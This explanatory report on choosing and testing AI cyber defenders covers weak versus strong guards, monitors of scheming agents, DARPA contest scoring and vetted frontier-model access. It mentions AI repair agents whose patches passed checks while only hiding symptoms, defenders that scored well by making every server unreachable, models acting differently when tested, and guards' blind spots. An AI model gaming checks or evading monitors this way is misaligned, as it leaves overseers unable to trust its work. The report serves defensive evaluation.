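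The target also contributed to the defense, since it had all the facts of the case and needed only a reason to doubt what it was hearing. In another test, adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when wardens could explain their warnings than when they could send only an alert, so the explanation mattered as well as the alert. Simulated targets followed the advice more closely than people did, so the simulations were an easier test for wardens than protecting people would be.

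The third reason, which is less encouraging, is that the adversary's general instructions were to persuade the target and did not mention a warden, so it had little reason to disguise its methods from one. An attacker that expects a warden is harder to defend against.

Network attacks differ on most of these points. An intruder can choose a machine that nobody is watching, and the traces it leaves are scattered among thousands of harmless records. Someone who notices a manipulation can refuse to go along with it, but a defender who notices an intrusion still has to work out which passwords to change and which machines to disconnect. On this reasoning, a weak model might still be good enough to detect an intrusion, but would be more likely to fail at responding to it.

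### The same question on a network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested a weak and a strong defender against the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6. The strong defender was also Opus 4.6, and the weak one was alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the security company that developed alias2-mini, so they had an interest in its success.

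The small model was close to harmless as an attacker. On eight simulated networks with no defender, it captured none of the 164 target files, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. If the small model could defend as well as Opus 4.6, it would be an excellent choice under the rule of least added risk.

It did match Opus 4.6 on two of those networks, which had 6 and 30 machines. With either model, a defender on a single machine usually delayed the attacker but still lost most of the files, while one that controlled every machine kept the attacker from capturing anything. The defender's permissions therefore mattered more than its capability. But on the larger network, both models won by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. This would have shut down a real company, and a very simple program could have done the same. Because the test counted only what the attacker captured,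 a reckless defender could score as well as a good one.

The two models performed differently on a more realistic company network. With no defender, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it found, in a little over four hours. Against Opus 4.6, it took control of 6 in about twelve hours. Against the small model, it again took control of 11, in under five hours. The small model noticed the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it then left important default passwords unchanged and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The comparison with the wardens would suggest this gap between detection and response, but the result comes from a single run of each pairing, with instructions that the researchers had written for Opus 4.6.

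Opus 4.6 also lost control of the network to the attacker, even though it had a half-hour head start, administrator passwords and a full map of the network. Matching the attacker's general ability was not enough for the defender in this case.

On another realistic network, modelled on a health-care provider and a government agency, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker and blocked it within 48 minutes. The small model mostly guarded the wrong places, and strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attacker. *ACEA* (2026), which describes a system for pitting AI attackers against AI defenders, gives an extreme example of a good result that the defender did not cause. One defence had a perfect record over thirty rounds without blocking anything, because the model it protected refused every request. A fair estimate credits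 a defender only with stopping attacks that would have succeeded without it.

Defenders with narrower jobs have done well. In *PocketAgents* (2026), each AI agent watched for one kind of suspicious traffic on a small simulated network and could respond only by blocking a connection. The agents contained 13 of 18 intrusions, and no files were stolen in those 13. The first block came between 26 and 76 seconds after the agent started work, well within the five minutes that the company with three servers allows. A success rate of 13 in 18 corresponds to a lead of about 166 points, but with so few trials the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 340.

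### Guarding an AI that is stronger than the guard

An organisation may also want a guard on its own defender, in case the defender errs or turns against it. One argument for using a weaker model as the guard is that it may be too limited to plan or hide a betrayal, so people can trust it in a way they can't yet trust a frontier model. The guard only has to notice that something looks wrong and tell a person. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes this approach as useful but limited, because the gap in capability can grow until the guard no longer understands the reasoning of the model it watches.

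Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, ask for a much stronger defender. They propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm, and the system would stop the action if that chance were too high. They require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent cannot easily get round it.

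Bengio and colleagues set this condition as a requirement for their design; it is not a measured result. It concerns general capability, whereas Engels and colleagues' games suggest that what matters is skill at the particular task. The weak wardens fell well short of the condition and still prevented most of the manipulation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bengio and colleagues have catastrophes in mind. A guard that lets 13.5 per cent of attacks through may be well worth having against pushy salesmen, but it is inadequate against an agent that needs to succeed only once.

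*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises two problems for the proposal. Its theorems show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, which supports the demand for an equally capable guard. But a trusted guard as capable as the untrusted agent would probably cost about as much to run, so there may be no reason to use the agent. The theorems concern blocking every attack, so they do not rule out a weak guard that blocks most of them. The second problem is harder to answer, although a system that only makes predictions cannot do the agent's work by itself.

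Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a partial answer. In their design, a separate, openly readable program supplies any action needed, and the predictor checks it. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous even with its guardrail in place. If somebody could build this, an organisation would have less reason to prefer a weak guard, because a strong one would add little risk. However, the proof covers only harm from hidden aims in the predictor, not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a guard could meet their safety standard and still lose to a clever attacker. They also specify part of the system only as a list of requirements, with no finished method for meeting them.

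### What newer measurements add

Most measurements from 2026 suggest that a guard's general capability matters less than Bengio and colleagues' condition implies. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a monitor question an agent while it worked. The agent completed fewer harmful side tasks, even when the monitor scored lower than the agent on a general capability index.

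Upgrading the guard has also brought small improvements. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), replacing Claude Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet lowered a measure of the guard's errors from 0.373 to 0.351, a gap that may be no larger than people's disagreements over the right answers. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between several frontier models as monitors. Those models were fairly close in ability, so the result has little bearing on weak guards, but it could be a sign of a ceiling on monitor performance.

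*The Oversight Gap* (2026) may offer the most useful result for a buyer. It tested nine models as monitors on a task where guessing would score 50 per cent and a perfect monitor 100. They averaged 60.9 per cent, with no detectable improvement among the more capable models, though a sample of nine could have revealed only a large effect. When the researchers told models exactly what to compare, their scores rose to almost 100 per cent. A 20-line program did just as well. On this task, a clear instruction improved monitoring more than any available model upgrade.

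More elaborate guards are not always better either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guards that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving the forecasts more influence did not steadily improve safety. It could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it greatly increased running costs.

When a job does need more skill, a team of agents can provide it instead of a stronger model. *ClawSentry* (2026) cites a Microsoft system in which more than a hundred specialised agents work together. The system scored 88.4 per cent on CyberGym, a test of skill with software flaws, compared with 83.1 per cent for the best single model. The added risk remains, because a team with more offensive skill than any single model is also more valuable to steal.

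### Arriving at a figure

Suppose that the company with three old servers expects 20 serious intrusion attempts over the next year and wants a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the attempts are independent, the defender needs a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each one, which takes a lead of about 1,036 points. If the company puts the servers behind a login page that blocks all but four of the attempts, the defender needs a lead of only about 756 points. If 100 points of general ability add 50 points of skill, the login page reduces the general ability the defender needs by about 560 points.

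A second guard can help in the same way. Two guards that each miss one intruder in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated. Each needs a lead of only 382 points, and together they catch as many intruders as a single guard with a lead of 798. But models often have the same blind spots, as the nine monitors in *The Oversight Gap* did, so adding a second copy of the same model, or even a model from a different company, may help much less. A fixed rule is more likely than a second model to make different mistakes. Either way, the company gets false alarms from both guards.

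Some of the required lead can come from outside the model. Elo scores are based on contest results, so they include everything that helps one side win, such as the owner's logs and its power to disconnect a server. The company should therefore measure its defender with these advantages in place, on copies of the three servers, against the strongest attacker it expects to meet. It also needs many trials. If the defender stops 100 staged intrusions out of 100, the company can be 95 per cent confident of a lead of only about 600 points. To confirm the 756-point lead it needs, the defender would have to stop about 234 in a row.

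## Testing defenders in automated competitions

A benchmark scores models by how many of the same fixed problems they solve. It can show that a model finds flaws or recognises intrusions, but it seldom shows whether the model will leave a working system alone when it should. In a contest, opponents react to the defender, which must keep its systems running and decide for itself which problem to work on next. A contest can therefore expose poor judgement and unreliability in a model with excellent benchmark scores.

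Much of the evidence comes from two competitions run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The entrants in both were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws, and sometimes exploit them, without human help.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven machines competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each machine ran its own copy of the same small network services, which the organisers had written with flaws. In each round of at least five minutes, a machine could attack the other six, replace its own services with patched versions, or do nothing. The final had 96 rounds and 82 services, and nobody could intervene while it ran.

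Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers designed the scoring. They could not reward security alone, because a program that does nothing at all is perfectly secure. They therefore multiplied three numbers for each service in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × attack.

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It depended on how many functional tests the service still passed and how much extra time and memory it used, whichever was worse. The first 5 per cent of extra time or memory was free.
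- **Security** was 2 if no opponent broke into the service that round, and 1 if any did.
- **Attack** was 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the machine broke into through that service.

A perfect round on one service was worth 400 points, a maximum that also appears in Lunge Technology's archive of the results, *Scores as of this round*. A machine that replaced a service scored nothing on it for one round, while its opponents studied the new version. Price and colleagues wanted this penalty to reflect the cost of downtime in real organisations.

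### When a patch costs more than the flaw

Suppose a service with a security flaw stays in play for ten rounds and its owner never attacks anyone. The service earns 200 points in a round when nobody breaks in and 100 when somebody does. If the owner installs a patch, they lose up to 200 points immediately. If the patch also slows the service enough to cut its availability to 0.8, they lose another 40 points in every later round.

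| What happens over ten rounds | Points |
|---|---|
| No patch, and nobody breaks in | 2,000 |
| A perfect patch at the start | 1,800 |
| No patch, and opponents break in during the last three rounds | 1,700 |
| A patch at the start that cuts availability to 0.8 | 1,440 |
| No patch, and opponents break in every round | 1,000 |
| A patch at the start that cuts availability to 0.5 | 900 |

These availability figures are illustrative, because DARPA did not tell the teams how it would convert slowdowns into points. But a patch that halves availability is worse than leaving the flaw open to attack in every round.

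Whether a patch is worth installing depends on how likely an attack is. A perfect patch gains 800 points if opponents would otherwise break in every round and loses 200 if they never would, so it is worth installing only if the chance of attack is above 20 per cent. If the patch slows the service slightly, cutting availability to 0.95, the chance has to be above 29 per cent. In the final, the machines broke into 20 of the 82 services, or 24 per cent. Patching everything would therefore have roughly broken even with perfect patches and lost points with slightly slow ones.

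Team Shellphish patched almost everything, expecting opponents to exploit about 70 per cent of the services (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). Its machine, Mechanical Phish, broke into the most services (15) and had the fewest of its own broken into (12), but it finished third with 254,452 points. It lost about 17,000 points just from the downtime after its patches.

The team then recalculated the result under other patching policies, keeping the machine's skill at finding and fixing flaws the same. If Mechanical Phish had never patched anything, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service just after attacking opponents through it, on the assumption that they would soon copy the attack, it would have scored 271,506 and won.

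A machine that did nothing would have come third, according to two estimates of its score. Team Shellphish estimates 255,678, and fuzyll's blog post *the only winning move* (2016) calculates 258,500 from the raw data. Both estimates may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked against unpatched ones.

Machines that did nothing scored so well in the final because all the attacks came from the competitors, who failed to break into most services. The qualifying round used nearly the same scoring formula, but there the organisers attacked every service with an exploit they knew would work, and a machine that did nothing scored zero. Price and colleagues suggest that such attacks in the final would have shown more of the machines' defensive ability.

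### How Mayhem decided when to patch, and won while idle

The winner, Mayhem, was built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh team whose captain, Alex Rebert, describes its strategy in Vamosi's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. Ideally, a machine would patch only the services that opponents were about to exploit in the next round. Mayhem had to predict which ones those were from indirect signs. If one of its services crashed, somebody had probably found a flaw. If Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, its opponents probably would too. When it could crash an opponent's service but not break in, it sent the crash anyway, to try to make the opponent patch needlessly and lose a round to downtime.

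Mayhem also compared patches before using one. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that it prepared several for each service, some that hardened the whole program and others that repaired a particular flaw. It replayed automatically generated tests to measure how each patch affected speed and function. If a patch added more than about 5 per cent overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original running unless it detected a likely attack on the service. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only ten services.

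Partway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting attacks and patches. Team Shellphish put Mayhem's last successful attack at round 49, while fuzyll describes it as idle for roughly the last 30 rounds. Its builders could see that it was still drawing power but sending no traffic. They asked to reboot it, but DARPA refused because the machines had to run without human help. Nobody established the cause. The builders' theories include a failing disk and a growing backlog of data, which would explain why Mayhem was still working on rounds that had already ended. The builders had never run it for that long.

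Mayhem still won by 8,006 points. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it scored about 11,700 points more in the first 30 rounds than a do-nothing machine would have. From round 50 to the end, it scored 272 fewer than a do-nothing machine would have. The runner-up, Xandra, was active throughout but gained only about 1,500 points on Mayhem in those 46 rounds, because there were few successful attacks to defend against.

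This suggests that Mayhem played well early on, but it should worry anyone who wants to use such a score to choose a defender, because a defender that has crashed can look the same as one with nothing to do. A test would reveal the difference only if it ran for as long as the defender will have to work and included attacks near the end.

The scores were also noisy. Before any patching, the machines were running identical services, yet their average availability differed by up to 1.6 percentage points. Team Shellphish, which had the lowest availability, calculates that swapping luck with the luckiest team would have made up a gap of 3.2 per cent, more than the gap between second and third place. Services could also interfere with one another. When Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply, so it withdrew those patches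 as well. Its score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second competition, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes its design. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

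The systems searched programs written in C and Java for flaws and no longer attacked one another. They had 12 hours to search an entire project or 6 to search a recent change to one. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch and up to 1 for judging whether a report of a flaw was correct. These rewards fell over time to half their value by the deadline. A system could earn up to 7 more points for linking findings about the same flaw, but an incorrect link turned that reward into a penalty. A patch counted only if it stopped every triggering input that any team or the organisers had for the flaw, not just the one the system had found itself.

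No patch went into a live service, so the score had no charge for downtime. It did have a charge for wasting developers' time with wrong submissions. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were correct, the organisers multiplied its score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>.

A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost none of its score, and one that was right half the time lost only about 6 per cent. Even this mild penalty decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but fewer than half of its submissions were correct. It lost 16.3 points and finished third, winning $1.5 million instead of the $3 million for second place. A company whose staff have to review each patch would want a much steeper penalty for mistakes.

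### What the systems found, and what it cost

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Sources give two sets of percentages because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, uses a total of 70, which gives 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which gives 86 and 68 per cent. Its article describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the teams had identified, but that share is 80 per cent (43 of 54). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

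They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches for them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, which would suit an organisation that has to fix flaws within hours. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per successful task, but a "task" could be any scoring submission, including a verdict on somebody else's report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total and, according to DARPA, patched 54 planted and real flaws, which works out at roughly $6,600 per flaw. One system working alone might cost less per flaw, since the seven systems often duplicated one another's work.

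### Reliability mattered more than sophistication

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the results. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring until the end of the seven-phase final. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Another system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then crashed because it had run out of resources.

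To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried much simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs to make it fail, found 34 of them. Two basic repair agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly patched 31 and 33 when given the inputs that triggered the flaws. In these laboratory tests, the tools did not have to divide their time among dozens of projects. Even so, the researchers judge that a system applying such basic techniques reliably in the real contest would have finished in the top three.

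An organisation could therefore gain more from making a modest defender dependable than from buying a stronger model. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models and split the work into small, well-defined steps that mid-range models could handle. Stronger reasoning still helped with the harder flaws. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this improvement to language models. The advantage was largest in Java, where fuzzing found only 4 of 23 flaws.

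Patches were a weaker point, because many passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Claude Code, one of the two repair agents, produced patches that passed the checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of those. For the other agent, the figure was 26 of 57. The reviewers found several kinds of mistake:

- Some patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of turns without correcting what made it endless.
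- Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open.
- Some changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.
- A few added new bugs, such as a memory leak.

The accuracy of the competitors' patches varied widely. About 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 79 per cent of Trail of Bits' and only 32 per cent of Theori's. Shellphish, which had entered again, got all of its patches right. It filtered them strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though the flaws it patched may also have been easier. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the result or had a language model criticise it. An organisation that tests a patching tool still needs people to read a sample of the patches, which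 took two person-weeks for the two basic agents.

After the final, DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered another $1.4 million to teams that built their systems into software for critical infrastructure, and all seven teams agreed to publish their code. The published systems are still not easy to adopt because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they ran on clusters of cloud computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small team of developers needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

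### Defending a simulated network

Both DARPA competitions dealt with software flaws. The CAGE challenges, which a defence research partnership of the Five Eyes countries began in 2021, instead test how well a defender contains and removes an attacker. The entrants are mostly programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated network, where a scripted attacker moves from machine to machine.

In the second challenge, the defender could only lose points. Each turn, it lost 0.1 for every ordinary computer the attacker fully controlled, 1 for every server the attacker controlled, and 10 if the attacker disrupted the most important server. The defender also lost 1 point whenever it wiped a machine and restored it from a clean copy, because the machine's users would lose its services. This equalled the penalty for leaving an ordinary computer under the attacker's control for ten turns, so restoring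 one was worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise stay longer or use it to reach a server. A fixed penalty is easy to apply, but it treats a spare laptop and a payroll server the same. The Cyber Grand Challenge measured the service that users lost, which is closer to what an organisation cares about.

Such defenders cope poorly with unfamiliar networks partly because a typical one takes in a fixed list of numbers describing each machine in the simulation and chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as "restore server 2". If the company adds a machine, neither list has a place for it. Even on a network of the same size, the defender may fail if it has learned that the attacker always goes through server 2 and the next attacker takes another route. Training on many different networks and attackers can reduce the problem, but a high score on the training network is weak evidence of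 how well the defender will do on any other.

General language models do not have fixed lists of this kind, but a test of them also needs a penalty for disruption. In the 2026 contest described earlier, both AI defenders protected a network of 30 machines by making every server unreachable, which would have scored zero under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula.

### Running a test of one's own

An organisation can run a smaller version of these contests. It needs copies of its own systems, a strong attacker that changes its approach when something fails, and ordinary traffic that the defender should leave alone. Scripted attacks known to work against an undefended system are also worth including, because without them a weak attacker may make every defender look good, as happened in 2016.

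The systems used in a competition should be new to the defender. Before the Cyber Grand Challenge final, Team Shellphish tested their patching method on programs from the qualifying round, and it broke or badly slowed fewer than 2 per cent of them. They decided that further testing was unnecessary. In the final, they had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches, or 22 per cent.

A competition should penalise defenders for the disruption they cause in the same units as for successful attacks. Suppose an online shop expects to lose £200,000 from each intrusion that reaches its payment server, and £100 for each minute that the server is down. It tests a strong AI model, a simple fixed rule and no defender. With no defender, the shop's other protections stop half of the attacks. The strong model stops 97 per cent but mistakenly interrupts payments for 30 minutes a week, while the fixed rule stops 90 per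 cent and interrupts them for 5 minutes.

| Defender | Expected yearly loss with 20 attacks | Expected yearly loss with 4 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000,000 | £400,000 |
| Fixed rule | £426,000 | £106,000 |
| Strong AI model | £276,000 | £180,000 |

The strong model is the better choice if the shop faces 20 attacks a year, but the fixed rule is better if it faces four. Team Shellphish made the same kind of mistake as a shop that planned for 20 attacks and got four. A test with an attack every hour would hide most of the harm from false alarms. The test therefore needs far more ordinary activity than attacks, or the organisation has to adjust the results to the attack rate it expects.

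The two comparison entries take few resources to run. The runs with no defender show how many attacks the shop's other protections would have stopped anyway. Comparing the weaker candidate with the stronger one shows whether the extra skill makes a difference, though a tie after only a few trials is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Any score can also reward the wrong behaviour, or as Price and colleagues put it, "you get what you measure". The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge padded their small programs with unnecessary data and calculations so that a minor change would not look like a huge slowdown. The organisers wanted teams to repair particular flaws, but teams removed the padding and used the space and time for general defences. Someone should therefore read the logs of the winning runs to see how the defender won, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

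## Choosing a model and deciding who may use it

Testing should leave an organisation with a short list of systems that meet its required chance of success. In late 2026, the terms of access to these systems vary widely. Some are open-weight, so the organisation can run them on its own computers. Others are frontier models that anyone can rent, though their developers may block most requests that look like hacking. Developers also offer defenders they have vetted access to frontier models with fewer blocks.

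Developers charge for rented models by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

| | Open-weight model run in-house | Public frontier model | Frontier model for vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hardware and staff | About $2 to $8 per million tokens read, and $10 to $40 per million written | The same as the public version at Anthropic, plus an application |
| Skill | Months behind the frontier, and much further behind for small models | Very high, but with most hacking-related work blocked | The highest available |
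| Who can see the data | Only the organisation | Usually the developer's automated systems | Usually the developer's automated systems |
| If access ends | Nobody can switch the model off | The defender stops working | The defender stops working |
| If a thief gets in | The thief gets a model that anyone can download | A stolen login gives access to the blocked version | A stolen login gives access to the version with fewer blocks |

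### What each option costs and risks

Suppose a flaw-finder reads 200 million tokens of code in a month and writes 10 million. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro would cost $500 at the prices listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 would cost $2,000 at the rates in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A hosting company would run the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for about $7, but the organisation would again be sending its data to an outsider. To keep the data private, the organisation would need its own hardware and someone to maintain it, which could easily cost more than $2,000 a month.

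A small in-house model or even a fixed rule may pass the tests for a narrow job, such as watching the three old servers, so a frontier model is worth its price mainly for finding unknown flaws.

Privacy matters more for a defensive AI than for most software because it reads source code, network maps and lists of unfixed flaws. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps customers' requests to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and the models' replies for at least 30 days. Automated systems scan this material because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without this storage, but Anthropic does not list Mythos under that exception.

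Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer needs staff to handle them. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

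Aybars Tuncdogan's RUSI commentary, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, recommends local models for the most sensitive code. Tuncdogan suggests that Britain build a platform that can switch between models, sending ordinary work to the best commercial one and secret work to a local one. A company could do the same on a small scale, and would then have a second model ready if it lost access to the first.

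Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the company suspended both models soon after launching them. Techzine reports that Washington had directed Anthropic to block access. The suspension followed US export controls prompted by a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The models had returned by 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

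An organisation should not let containment depend on a single rented model. Losing access to the model for a few weeks would only delay a search for unknown flaws, but it would be disastrous for a defender that has to disconnect a server within five minutes.

### The same model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model at the same price, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for Mythos.

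The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check what passes between the user and the model and block whatever looks dangerous. Fable and Mythos therefore have the same capability, even though Fable refuses more work. A test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, so a low hacking score is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. Thieves who copied the model from Anthropic's computers could leave the classifiers behind, so it would hardly matter which version they stole.

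Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work and some harmless programming. The programme offers vetted users three tiers of access, Defense, Red Team and Specialized, with safeguards that vary by tier. Business customers can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense. Work that may require approval includes authorised penetration testing and confirming that an exploit works.

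Many defenders do neither. If Fable works well for an organisation that sorts alerts or installs patches, as it may, the organisation has no reason to take on a less restricted model. It should test Fable on its own tasks, because even a capable model has failed if it refuses to continue halfway through an incident.

### From a few dozen organisations to an open application

The split grew out of a much stricter arrangement. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to a group of large companies and institutions, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which the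 model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about three times the price of Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that hides them but would let Anthropic prove later that it had known them.

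Access widened quickly. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*. It also let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, Claude Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October. At the end of November, it gave vetted US public-sector teams access to Mythos 5.2 in a government section of Amazon's cloud.

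OpenAI has taken a similar route. In September, it said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). It also runs a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who applied to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, calls them similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. A buyer may therefore find less difference between the two schemes than between the models' results on its own tests.

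### What the defenders found, and how little they fixed

Some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days, a job the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Mythos Preview also reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had found 22. Tuncdogan points out that nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were.

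In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity examined the public record and found that by November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217, or 0.6 per cent, as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. Anthropic said 94.2 per cent of its findings were real, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

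These figures do not cover all the repairs. Only about a fifth of the findings are public, repairs may be recorded late, and the 129,000 flaws come from a separate count by organisations that may have fixed many of their own. Some reports that curl's maintainers rejected could also describe real bugs that don't affect security. Even so, the gap is too large for incomplete records alone to explain, and it suggests that open-source projects lack people to check and repair flaws more than they lack ways to find them.

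An organisation should compare how many flaws a model finds with how many its staff can fix. If they can fix 20 a month, replacing a model that finds 30 with one that finds 300 may achieve little, unless the stronger model is also better at picking out the most dangerous flaws or writing reliable patches. The list of unfixed flaws would also grow faster, and it would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

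### How long a head start lasts

The case for giving defenders the stronger model first is that they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic's security researchers expect defence to win in the long run but expect the transition to be "fraught", according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's lead over other large developers is short. By September, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that it considered critically capable at hacking. Tuncdogan also cites 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese company that has reported significant progress with its own flaw-finding system. Buzz, an Israeli start-up, says six engineers took three weeks to build a tool that exploits known flaws 98 per cent of the time. Exploiting known flaws is much easier than finding unknown ones, however.

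The lag of open-weight models matters more for attackers without a large developer's resources. If the four-to-six-month lag that AISI's reporting suggests also applied to hacking, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and October 2026, and would match the best models of November 2026 by about May 2027. The second estimate fits the NCSC's expectation that open models will reach comparable skill during 2027. But skill at finding flaws may spread more slowly than general ability. Brad Medairy, who runs Booz Allen's national cybersecurity business, says the firm's research shows that American models still have a clear advantage at finding flaws. He has an interest in saying so, because the firm sells security services to the US government.

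In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies also warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Many of these companies sell defensive products and could profit from the warning, but intelligence agencies had given the same timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

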